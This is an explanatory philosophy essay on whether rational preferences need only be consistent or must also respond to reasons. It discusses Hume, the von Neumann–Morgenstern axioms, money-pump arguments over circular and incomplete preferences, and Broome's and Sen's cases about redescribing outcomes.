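# Must rational preferences only be consistent, or must they also respond to reasons?

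## The two views and the concepts they use

Theories of practical rationality are accounts of what makes a choice, or the preference behind it, rational or irrational. Much of the modern debate starts from a remark by the Scottish philosopher David Hume in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that a man could prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his own finger without going against reason. He also thought it would not be contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he knew to be his lesser good over his greater one.

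Hume was making a claim about what reason can find fault with, not recommending such preferences. He thought reason judges what is true and what causes what, and a person with a monstrous preference may not have made a mistake about either. Decision theorists and many economists still work with a version of this idea, taking a person's preferences as given and asking only whether they are consistent with one another. Their opponents hold that a preference can be a mistake, much as a belief can, and that a rational person forms and revises preferences by thinking about the reasons for them. On their account, the man who would let the world end to save his finger is making a mistake, even if all his preferences are consistent.

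### Preference, consistency and utility

A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another. Theorists disagree about what sort of attitude it is. Economists who favour "revealed preference" identify it with a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think of it as a judgement that one option is more desirable than another. On this view, the judgement explains the choice and so is distinct from it.

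That second reading is compatible with the view that rational preferences need only be consistent, even though judgements can be false. Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, examines the theory of the philosopher Richard Bradley, who treats preferences as judgements of desirability and leaves open that there are objective facts about value for them to get wrong. Bradley nonetheless holds that rationality consists in making consistent judgements and choosing well in the light of them, even if some are mistaken. So one can think that preferences are subject to a standard beyond consistency and still deny that it is a standard of rationality.

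Consistency has a fairly exact meaning here, and a holiday will do to explain it. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Write X ≼ Y for "she finds Y at least as good as X". The standard conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: for any two options, either X ≼ Y or Y ≼ X. She can rank every pair of cities, if only as equals.
- Transitivity: if X ≼ Y and Y ≼ Z, then X ≼ Z. Having put Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, she may not put Amsterdam above Cardiff.
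- Independence: if X ≼ Y, then a gamble that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z is no better than one that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z. She should like a raffle ticket with one chance in ten of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, at least as well as a ticket with one chance in ten of Bangkok, and Amsterdam otherwise. Both tickets carry the same large chance of Amsterdam, so it should make no difference.
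- Continuity: if X ≼ Y ≼ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Completeness is the easiest of these to doubt. A reasonable person might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers therefore replace completeness with a weaker requirement, that a person could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking any of the other rules.

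In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about these four axioms. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the gambles over them, including gambles whose prizes are further gambles. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by its probability:

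EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

The numbers come from her choices between gambles. Her ranking of the three cities tells us very little by itself: 3, 2 and 1 would fit it, and so would 100, 2 and 1. To find out where Bangkok really sits, offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. In the worked example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Then

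u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4 instead of 0.75, but nothing about her would have changed. We can use the utilities to work out her other choices. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.6 on the original scale, so she will choose Bangkok over it. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 80 per cent, she will choose the gamble.

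On the usual understanding, Bangkok has more utility than the 60 per cent gamble because the traveller prefers it, not the other way round. Economists once explained preference by the quantity of pleasure each option would bring, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure such quantities, and preference became the basic notion. In Thoma's description of the standard reading, what economists now call utility is a convenient way of representing preferences. The traveller need not have any numbers in her head, and the numbers don't measure how much she cares compared with anybody else. A second traveller could have the same numbers and think Cardiff merely the best of a bad lot.

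The same procedure works for Hume's man, who ranks an undisturbed afternoon first, the end of the world second and a scratched finger last. If he is indifferent between the end of the world and a gamble with a 10% chance of the afternoon and a 90% chance of the scratch, then the end of the world has a utility of 0.1 on a scale where the scratch is 0 and the afternoon is 1. If he ranks all his gambles in line with these utilities, he satisfies every axiom and maximises expected utility, just as the traveller does. Having a utility function means only that his aims are consistent with one another, which is no evidence that they are good ones.

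### Which preferences are in dispute

Everyone in this debate agrees that a person's *derived* preferences, which rank means and gambles, should change when her beliefs change. Suppose a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A dry walk without it is very comfortable (utility 1), any walk with it is fairly comfortable (0.8), and a wet walk without it is miserable (0). The expected utility of leaving it at home equals the chance of dry weather, so she should take it once the chance of rain passes 20 per cent. A new forecast can therefore reverse her preference about the umbrella without changing her ranking of the three kinds of walk. That ranking is *fundamental*, meaning that it concerns outcomes described fully enough that no further news about their consequences could bear on it.

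Hume agreed about derived desires. He wrote that he might long for a fruit because he believes it to be delicious, but that the longing stops when he is convinced that he is mistaken. Similarly, he becomes indifferent to actions he wills only as a means as soon as he learns that they won't work.

A man who dreads a scratch because he thinks it will give him a fatal infection is no problem for either view, and a doctor may be able to talk him out of his fear. The man in Hume's famous sentence has no such belief. He knows what a scratch is and what the end of the world is, and he still prefers the end of the world. The two views differ on whether anything could show him to be irrational.

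Real preferences are harder to sort into the two kinds than the umbrella example suggests. People often can't say whether they want a thing for itself or for what they expect from it, and a stubborn preference may rest on a belief that nobody had thought to question. Defenders of the consistency view can therefore say more about apparently misguided preferences than Hume's example implies. They can attribute many of them to misinformation and criticise the beliefs behind them.

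### Reasons, and two ways of being irrational

Hume wrote about reason as a faculty of the mind, but philosophers now tend to write about reasons, meaning considerations, and distinguish two kinds. A normative reason counts in favour of doing or preferring something, and a motivating reason is one that guides the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be what motivates her. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks, which motivates her but does not justify the tax. A person can also be motivated by a mistake. Derek Parfit imagines jumping into a canal because of a false belief, when he has no normative reason to jump. If he has also failed to notice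 that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate him.

Whether responding to reasons requires more than consistency depends on what gives a normative reason its force. On a simple desire-based account, a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps explain how the action would get her something she wants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ronnie wants to dance, so the prospect of dancing at a party gives Ronnie a reason to go. Reasons of this kind can correct a derived preference, such as a preference for staying in, but they can count for or against the wish to dance only through other things Ronnie wants. Someone could therefore say that rational people respond to reasons, mean only reasons of this kind, and still hold the consistency view. The reasons view needs considerations that count for or against a fundamental preference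 whatever the agent wants. Value-based accounts, which tie reasons to what is good or worthwhile, are one way to supply them.

Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, draw a matching distinction within rationality itself, between structural and substantive rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes, and substantive rationality is having attitudes that are reasonable. They introduce the distinction with Tom, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't. Tom's belief that he is Superman goes against his evidence, and his three beliefs are inconsistent. His brother Tim also believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but he believes that he himself can fly too. Tim's beliefs fit his evidence less well than Tom's but are more consistent, and it is hard to describe both differences with a single notion of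 rationality.

In Fogal and Worsnip's practical example, Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Counting them gives her no great pleasure, serves no other purpose, and keeps her from better things. She knows that she can't finish unless she keeps a running total, but she can't be bothered to keep one. Her failure to intend the means to her end is a structural fault. Fogal and Worsnip consider having that end a substantive fault. They apply the distinction to preferences as well as to beliefs and intentions.

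Fogal and Worsnip conclude that substantive rationality depends on the reasons a person's evidence supports, not on all the facts or on whatever she happens to believe. Someone who drinks petrol that a barman has served as gin and tonic is unlucky but not irrational, if it looks and smells like gin and tonic. Someone who drinks it from a glass in a mechanic's garage, when it reeks of petrol, is irrational even if he sincerely believes that it is gin. A defender of the reasons view can accept this and still object to Hume's man, because the evidence about scratches and the end of the world is fully available to him.

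Not everyone agrees that rationality comes in two kinds. In a 2007 paper that Fogal and Worsnip discuss, John Broome suggested that whatever is true in the idea of responding to reasons is a form of coherence: a rational person intends to do what she *believes* her reasons require. This requirement depends only on what the person believes about her reasons, so a man as wrong about what is worth doing as Tim is about flying could still meet it.

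### Four positions

Views about fundamental preferences range from very permissive to fairly demanding. The most permissive is that no preference can be irrational, so even a muddled set of preferences breaks no rule. Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), calls someone who holds this view an "extreme Humean". The view is motivated by Hume's argument about passions. A belief represents the world, accurately or inaccurately, but Hume thought that a passion represents nothing and so can't be false. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to some further object than does his being thirsty, or more than five feet tall. One can take this further than Hume did and say that two preferences can't contradict each other either. If so, a person can prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea without any contradiction among those preferences.

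Hume himself fits awkwardly in this group. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that won't achieve their end. He added that, strictly, the judgement is at fault rather than the passion. Sylvan observes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that philosophers often attribute a milder doctrine to Hume, that rationality is only about means, but perhaps wrongly.

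The consistency view, which Broome calls moderate Humeanism, adds that some *patterns* of preference are irrational although no single preference is. He lists two sorts of constraint. One links means to ends: if action A leads to a result you prefer to the result of action B, and you don't care about the actions for their own sake, it is irrational to prefer B to A. The other is consistency in the sense of the axioms. (Broome thinks that the position is unstable, and that its holders must either go to the extreme or stop being Humeans.)

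Much of the appeal of the view that rational preferences need only be consistent is that it respects people's autonomy. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, use spinach as an example. Popeye likes it, which surely gives him a reason to eat some. Mary doesn't like it and sees no other benefit in eating it. Fehige and Wessels argue that an account of rationality that required her to eat it whatever she wanted would make reason "dictatorial", and that nobody would care to apply it to their own affairs. The underlying worry is paternalism, since experts who can declare a person's ends irrational may feel entitled to overrule her for her own good.

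The worry is serious in politics, but it is incomplete as an argument about rationality. I can think my neighbour's ambitions are foolish and also think they are none of my business. Getting from "her aim is irrational" to "we may stop her" requires another premise, which a believer in the reasons view can reject.

Economists have a more technical motive for leaving preferences alone. They often judge an economy by how well it gives people what they want. *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* compares doing this when the economy also shapes those wants to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. It attributes economists' persistence in treating preferences as fixed to this difficulty. This explains why the assumption is useful, but not whether it is true of rational people.

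The case against the consistency view rests on the preferences it allows. Fehige and Wessels, who are sympathetic to giving preferences the central role, mention a preference for eating mud and a preference for exterminating a racial minority. Either might belong to a consistent set. The second example is more shocking but, I think, the weaker argument about rationality. A Humean can call the would-be exterminator wicked, and oppose him with all her strength, without having to call him irrational. A self-destructive or pointless aim is harder for her to criticize, because it may wrong nobody else. If something is wrong with a man who ruins himself for nothing, "irrational" seems the natural word for it.

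Defenders of a procedural view try to keep the respect for autonomy while counting fewer of these cases as rational. They say that a preference is rational if it would survive a suitable process, such as vivid reflection on the facts, or if it came about in a suitable way, for instance without brainwashing. The view is attractive because the standard comes from the agent. The mud-eater is asked only to picture the mud properly and see whether he still wants it. He might still want it, and Fehige and Wessels's defender of preferences accepts this consequence, saying that we should stop calling people irrational if they *really* want to eat mud, consistently and with full understanding of what it would be like.

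Someone who holds the reasons view won't accept that. She thinks reflection matters because it helps people notice what counts for and against an option, and a person can reflect at length and still miss it. Her best evidence is the experience of deliberating. Thoma reports Bradley's point that a person deciding what to do is trying to work out which options are actually desirable, not only to discover her own desires. If that description is fair, it seems possible to deliberate badly even about ends.

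A theorist who holds that preferences must respond to reasons does need to say which reasons there are. Fehige and Wessels press this demand on behalf of consistency theorists. They ask whether a preference should count as irrational merely because it is rare or "unnatural", and whether any verdict on ends could be more than arbitrary. The example of Talia and her lawn does not fully answer them. Her counting looks irrational partly because it keeps her from better things. If she would rather be doing those things, her preferences conflict, and a consistency theorist can diagnose that. We get a clear case only if Talia has weighed everything else she could do with the afternoon, misunderstands nothing, has consistent preferences, and still prefers to count.

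## A trader who pays to go in circles: why consistency is demanded

Talia's aim may be pointless, but her preferences fit together. Other people have preferences that each look sensible but don't fit together. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a story from 1955 about an academic choosing among three contracts. Contract A would make her a full professor on $5,000 a year, contract B an associate professor on $5,500, and contract C an assistant professor on $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title makes up for slightly lower pay. But she prefers C to A, because a gap of $1,000 is too large to ignore.

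She starts with contract A, and the dean offers to exchange it for C for a dollar. She prefers C, so she pays. He then offers to exchange C for B for another dollar, and B for A for a third. She prefers each new contract to the one she gives up, yet she ends up with the contract she started with and $3 less. (Gustafsson's dean charges $20 a swap and makes $60.) Since she still prefers C to A, he can repeat the same trades.

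Philosophers call a person in this position a money pump. They use the story to argue that circular preferences, the clearest violation of transitivity, are irrational. The argument works only if her loss comes from her preferences and not from something else, such as haste or ignorance of the dean's plan.

### Whether foresight or resolve can save her

She could refuse to pay for any swap, however much she prefers the other contract. Gustafsson answers that anyone who prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, so the trader must be willing to accept some loss or discomfort, perhaps a tiny one, to get the contract she prefers. It could be a little money, an hour of her time, or the embarrassment of changing her mind again.

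Foresight is a better defence. Suppose the dean announces all three offers in advance. The trader can then reason backwards from the last offer, which decision theorists call backward induction. If she held B, she would pay a third dollar for A, so swapping C for B would leave her with A and $3 poorer. She would rather keep C and be $1 poorer, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. As in any ordinary purchase, she has paid for something she prefers to what she had.

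Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a sequence of offers that exploits her anyway. The dean now makes up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A and pays $1 | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She gets B for nothing | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets C for nothing | She keeps A for nothing |

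At offer 3 she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At offer 2, then, she is in effect choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Offer 1 is therefore a choice between getting B and having A with a dollar less. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer sequence of the same kind could cost her more than a million dollars, as long as small changes in price don't alter her preferences.

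An earlier money pump, from Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), also worked on traders who look ahead. But it relied on the questionable assumption that a trader would still trust her own rationality after making a choice she considered irrational. In the newer sequence, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so the argument doesn't need that assumption.

Gustafsson accepts that paying the dollar is sensible, since she knows that she would not stick with A if she refused. He objects to her circular preferences, which keep her from getting the free contract.

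She could save the dollar by deciding at the outset to keep A and refuse every offer, the kind of policy Edward McClennen defended as "resolute choice". But at offer 3 she would have to turn down C, which she prefers, even though she could no longer lose any money by taking it. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational. Her preferences are supposed to take into account everything she cares about, so if she still prefers C on balance, her old plan gives her no reason to refuse it.

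Gustafsson has separate answers to other versions of the policy. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she escapes by giving up her circular preferences, so the argument against them succeeds. If the plan makes her unable to accept C, she had an extra option at the start, like Odysseus, who could have himself tied to the mast, and the dean could have charged her for it. She might also describe the outcomes more finely and say that she prefers "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having abandoned it". Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake after the reasons for adopting it have lapsed. Here a leading defence of consistency relies on something other than consistency, because it restricts what a rational person may care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory.

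Resolve looks more attractive in a case invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that gives him electric shocks, with settings from no pain to agony. In Thoma (2017), *Advice for the Steady*, the device has 1,000 settings, and he receives $10,000 each time he goes up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up. But at the top, he would gladly return all the money to be free of pain. A sensible person in his place would surely stop partway, which means refusing a step that he prefers to take.

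Chrisoula Andreou, in *Choosing Well* (2023), argues that rationality can require just that. She thinks that people judge outcomes as good or terrible as well as ranking them in pairs, and that a rational person does not let a series of choices leave her in a worse category than necessary. On her view, circular preferences are permissible as long as one doesn't always act on them. Rabinowicz takes a position between hers and Gustafsson's. He accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he thinks rationality governs actions one at a time and so does not require resolve. Quinn's example counts against judging each step by itself, since no single step ruins the man.

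### Options she cannot rank

The dean's scheme relies on the academic preferring one contract in every pair. Completeness, the axiom that she can rank any two options, needs a separate argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) illustrates a violation of completeness with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose their owner prefers neither to the other. If she is indifferent, as she would be between two pots of ten dollars, then adding a dollar to either one would make her prefer it. But if she still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, she is not indifferent, and the two are unranked.

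Many philosophers who think that preferences should answer to reasons would expect this. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. The considerations on the two sides are so different in kind that there may be neither a winner nor an exact tie. Joseph Raz treated insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of values that have no common measure. Ruth Chang has argued that such options may still be comparable, because they may be "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal. On either account, someone who weighed the reasons perfectly might have no ranking to give, and an axiom that required one would require her to go beyond her reasons.

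The example of the extra dollar does not prove that a ranking can have gaps, though. It rules out indifference only if we assume a form of transitivity, namely that someone indifferent between the egg and the album must prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that one could instead assume completeness and conclude from the same responses that transitivity fails. The example therefore supports gaps only for someone who is already more confident in transitivity than in completeness.

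A person with gaps in her ranking does risk losing money. In a scheme that Thornley and Gustafsson both credit to Chang, she starts with the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album in exchange for both, and since she doesn't prefer what she has, she may agree. He then offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so she may agree again, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But nothing compels her to make either trade, and she may stop at the album, so the dealer can't count on a profit.

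Gustafsson therefore constructs a sequence that is meant to compel her. The owner has the egg, and the dealer makes her these offers in order, stopping when she accepts one:

- keep the egg and pay $1;
- keep the egg and pay $2;
- swap the egg for the album;
- swap the egg for a slightly damaged copy of the album.

If she declines them all, she keeps the egg for nothing. At the last offer she has no ranking of the egg and the damaged album, so she might take either. Declining the good album therefore risks leaving her with the damaged one, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the good album. Gustafsson holds that taking such a risk is irrational, so the trader would accept the good album if offered it. When the dealer asks for $2, she is therefore choosing between the good album and the egg less $2. These are also unranked, so again she might choose either. By the same principle,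 she should pay the $1 at the start to avoid the risk of paying $2.

Thornley replies that the trader can follow a simple rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she has declined the good album, she will not take the damaged one, and if she has refused to pay $1, she will not pay $2. She can decline everything and keep the egg without acting against any of her preferences.

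If her strict preferences are transitive and she can see what is coming, the rule will never force her to choose the option she likes less. Suppose the rule forbade one of two remaining options because she likes it less than something she declined, and she liked the other option even less. By transitivity, she would like both less than what she declined. She would have seen that the path led only to worse options, and would not have taken it.

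Gustafsson objects to treating such a rule as a requirement. He sees nothing irrational in the trader taking the damaged album over an egg that she doesn't prefer to it, since the good album is no longer available by then. He may be right, but Thornley needs only the weaker claim that she *can* follow the rule without acting against her preferences. Gustafsson's principle, meanwhile, requires her to pay for protection against her own later choice even if she is certain that she will choose the egg. That is hard to accept, because the later choice is up to her.

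A more troublesome objection is that someone who always follows the rule comes to behave as though she had completed her ranking. After declining the album, she will reliably pick the egg over the damaged copy, as if she preferred it. If chance also decides which offers she gets, she may have to settle in advance how she would respond to each, and then there is little difference between having a policy and having a preference. Some difference remains, because she can begin the next series of trades without ranking eggs against albums.

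Thornley was arguing against the claim that advanced artificial agents must act as expected-utility maximisers or else lose things they want. He points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. The dispute over completeness also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for the rest of transitivity, for independence and for continuity all presuppose it. Those arguments therefore do not apply to anyone who may rationally leave options unranked. His argument against the academic still applies, because it uses only her strict preferences.

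### What the loss proves

Gustafsson points out that a person who doesn't care about having more money does nothing irrational in giving it away. The argument must therefore appeal to something the academic wants, and Thoma asks what this could be. If we judge by her preferences among complete outcomes, whatever she ends up with will frustrate one of them. Contract A frustrates her preference for C, and C frustrates her preference for B. Finishing with A less a dollar frustrates her preference for A. Only the last looks like a blunder. Thoma explains this by saying that the academic has a more basic desire for money, and has given some up without gaining anything else she wants.

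Thoma argued in 2017 that no rule framed only in terms of preferences among outcomes could single out the blunder. Her 2024 article *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* describes one that does. Under this rule, the academic rejects an option if she prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything she would choose that option over. She prefers A to A less a dollar and also to B, the only contract she would choose A less a dollar over. So the rule forbids paying but permits A, B and C. If she applied it to whole sequences of choices, she could keep her circular preferences without losing money, although she would sometimes have to choose against a preference.

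The same article gives another reason to look at what underlies preferences. People usually begin deliberating with what they like and dislike about each option and rank the options only near the end, so they can get the ranking wrong. Someone who wanted the dollar but came to prefer A minus a dollar to A would have made that kind of mistake even if her preferences were not circular. On this account, preferences can be mistaken, but it does not go as far as the reasons view because it still judges them by what she herself cares about.

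If the academic is judged only by what she cares about, she has to be consistent only when consistency serves something she cares about. She could avoid the loss by ignoring a preference at the crucial moment, or by changing it for an afternoon. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality rules out these escapes only for people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. Most people have some such desire, because it is hard to plan a life, or to share one, without that stability. But a theory that takes desires as given can't require people to have it.

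Experiments suggest that people's preferences often lack this stability. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes one in which students compared a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and a job paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. But when asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as the first job, most gave a figure above $36,500, which implied that they preferred the first job. Psychologists have found many such reversals and often conclude that people construct their preferences when asked for them.

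Kim argues that nobody could be required to be consistent across every possible decision, since nobody can grasp all the outcomes in full detail. He defends a more local demand, that a person's judgements should cohere for the purpose of the goals she is pursuing. Gustafsson replies that a person with a limited mind needs only a procedure that would produce a ranking if she compared two options, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the sum of every pair of numbers. The students' answers are a problem for this reply too, because their procedure seems to give different results depending on how they are asked.

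### Whether coherence has authority of its own

Defenders of the reasons view can explain what is wrong with the academic's preferences without mentioning money. If reasons support A over B and B over C, they presumably support A over C as well, so at least one of her three preferences must be mistaken. On this account, the circle shows that she has misjudged the reasons somewhere, though not where, much as three inconsistent measurements of a field show that at least one of them is wrong. The dean's profit is a further consequence of her error.

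Niko Kolodny, Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter have defended general versions of this idea. According to Safaei's *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (2024), Lord and Kiesewetter hold that rationality consists entirely in responding correctly to reasons, so whenever an incoherent set of attitudes is irrational, at least one of those attitudes is a bad response to reasons. Broome disagrees, since he treats requirements of coherence, such as intending what you believe you ought to do, as fundamental. The two sides also differ on whether the fact that rationality requires something is itself a reason to do it. Defenders of the reasons view typically deny this because they think the reasons already existed.

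The hardest cases for them are those in which an incoherent person seems to do the sensible thing. In Safaei's version of the petrol example, a barman has served Bernard a glass of petrol, and Bernard reasonably believes that he ought to drink it. If he doesn't drink it, he does what the facts favour, yet he seems irrational. Lord answers that only the reasons a person possesses bear on her rationality. Bernard doesn't know that the glass contains petrol, so he can't be responding to that fact when he leaves it alone.

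Safaei argues that this answer doesn't cover every case, because a person can possess a reason by knowing how to respond to it, without having evidence that it is a reason. Suppose an experienced nurse's training and charts support the belief that she ought to send a patient home. She has also learned to respond to slight signs of trouble that she could not describe or defend, and she doesn't intend to discharge him. The reasons she possesses may permit both her belief and her lack of intention. If the mismatch is still irrational, as Safaei thinks, her irrationality can't consist in responding badly to reasons. A defender of Lord could deny that she is irrational and say she is lucky that her instincts are better than her opinions. That is plausible for the nurse, but it means giving up the principle that a rational person intends to do what she reasonably believes she ought to do.

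Circular preferences raise a similar difficulty if reasons leave some options unranked. Suppose reasons permit the owner of the egg to prefer either the egg or the album, and would still permit either preference if the egg came with a dollar. She could then prefer the egg alone to the album, the album to the egg with a dollar, and the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Her reasons permit each preference, but together the three form a circle that a dealer could exploit. A reasons theorist can rule out the circle by holding that a rational person has no preference between options that reasons do not rank. Gaps in her ranking would then be required, not just permitted. A theorist who rejects this requirement has to agree with Broome that something besides the reasons for each preference counts against holding all three.

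## A holiday choice that looks circular: whether consistency can stand alone

Broome thinks that coherence matters in its own right, but he denies that it can be the whole of rationality. In his example, a man called Maurice is choosing a holiday. Maurice would choose staying at home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. If H is home, R is Rome and M is mountaineering, his preferences run H > R > M > H, the same circle as the academic's preferences among her three contracts.

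*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out Maurice's explanation. Maurice worries that he would look like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay home, but not if he turned down Rome. So "home" covers two outcomes that he regards differently: staying home when Rome was the alternative (Hr) and staying home when mountaineering was (Hm). His preferences are then Hr > R > M > Hm, which runs from best to worst without a circle.

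### How the defence proves too much

Maurice's defence sounds reasonable, but anybody who chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X could use it, whatever the three options are.

1. Label each option with its alternative, so that X becomes X(Y) when the other option is Y, and X(Z) when the other option is Z. The three options are now six.
2. Her choices show that she prefers X(Y) to Y(X), Y(Z) to Z(Y), and Z(X) to X(Z).
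3. Preferences can violate transitivity only if they share options, as when Y is the worse of one pair and the better of the next. None of the six options appears in more than one of her preferences, so they can't violate it.
4. Give every option she chose a utility of 1 and every option she rejected a utility of 0. Each of her choices now maximises utility.

The same method works for any number of options. The academic who paid the dean to go round in circles could use it too, though she would still have lost money. If every difference between alternatives may count as a different outcome, no set of choices can violate transitivity. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Decision theorists had noticed the danger earlier. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote a 1975 warning from the psychologist Amos Tversky about counting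 regret as part of a gamble's outcome. He wrote that the theory becomes empty if nothing limits how people interpret outcomes.

Transitivity still constrains preferences that Maurice could never act on. If he ranks all four outcomes, Hr > R > M > Hm commits him to preferring Hr to Hm. Nobody could offer him that choice, because each of those outcomes includes a fact about what the other option was. Broome's complaint is about *practical* preferences, meaning preferences among options a person might have to choose between.

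He suggests two remedies. The "principle of individuation" counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The "requirement of indifference" lets Maurice distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one.

If it is silly to mind looking like a coward, Maurice is irrational under both rules. The principle of individuation treats Hr and Hm as the same outcome, which makes his preferences circular again. The requirement of indifference treats them as two outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them, and his other preferences put Hr above Hm. If it is sensible to mind looking like a coward, his preferences satisfy both rules. Nobody can apply either rule without first deciding what it is sensible to mind.

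The consistency view doesn't allow anyone to treat that decision as a requirement of rationality. Broome therefore thinks a moderate Humean must either give up being a Humean or reject both remedies and, like an extreme Humean, permit any pattern of practical preferences.

Baccelli and Mongin find the phrase "makes it rational" ambiguous. It could mean that a preference fits the person's other desires and beliefs, or that those desires and beliefs are themselves justified. A consistency theorist could accept Broome's principle on the first reading. Maurice wants not to look like a coward, and his preference for Hr over Hm fits that wish whether or not the wish itself is sensible. But the theorist then needs to know that Maurice really has the wish, because an onlooker could invent one for anybody.

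### The polite guest

Some limit on redescription seems necessary, but banning it would be absurd. Mamou adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for his host. He takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Between the two apples, he takes the small one out of politeness. If we describe his options only as fruit, his preferences are circular, but nobody would think him confused.

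Sen's own examples go further, because they make it hard to attribute any ranking of the options to the chooser. Someone offered small, medium and large slices of cake takes the medium one, but when there are only small and medium slices, she takes the small. If she were going by a ranking of slices, removing the large one would not make her switch from medium to small. In the other example, a woman would choose to go to an acquaintance's house for tea over not going. When she hears that she could have either tea or cocaine there, she decides not to go, because the offer of cocaine, which doesn't tempt her, has changed what she thinks of her acquaintance.

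Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". In another essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (online 2012), he answered yes, but allowed that there are still pragmatic reasons for using internal consistency conditions.

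Baccelli and Mongin describe a model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that shows how the missing information can explain choices that look inconsistent. In their model, a norm rules out some of the options in each set, and the person chooses from the rest. Suppose that the norm rules out the largest slice on the plate and the guest likes cake. When there is a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium. If only the small and medium slices are on the plate, she has to take the small one, though she likes cake just as much as before. Once we know the norm, we can also identify choices that would be odd, such as taking the smallest of the three slices.

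Baccelli and Mongin still aren't satisfied. The usual rule is that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. They adapt the rule to allow for the norm, but it holds only because it doesn't apply to the guest's two choices, since the medium slice is no longer permissible when it is the larger of two. They would like the axioms of a good theory to *imply* the polite choices, given her other preferences, not just permit them.

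Sen's conclusion is a serious problem for economists who identify preferences with choices. It is less of a problem for the consistency view, because a philosopher who thinks of preferences as attitudes can agree with Sen that we need to know the guest's aims. She doesn't have to approve of them, since a guest who always took the largest slice out of spite would also be consistent. These aims are outside the guest's choices, but they are still the guest's own, and nothing in the fruit or cake examples requires us to ask whether they are good.

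### Asking Maurice what he cares about

Several replies to Broome try to limit redescription by appealing to Maurice's own concerns. In a 1996 article, James Dreier proposes asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because of how the two options are related. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but didn't care how the options were related, he is irrational after all.

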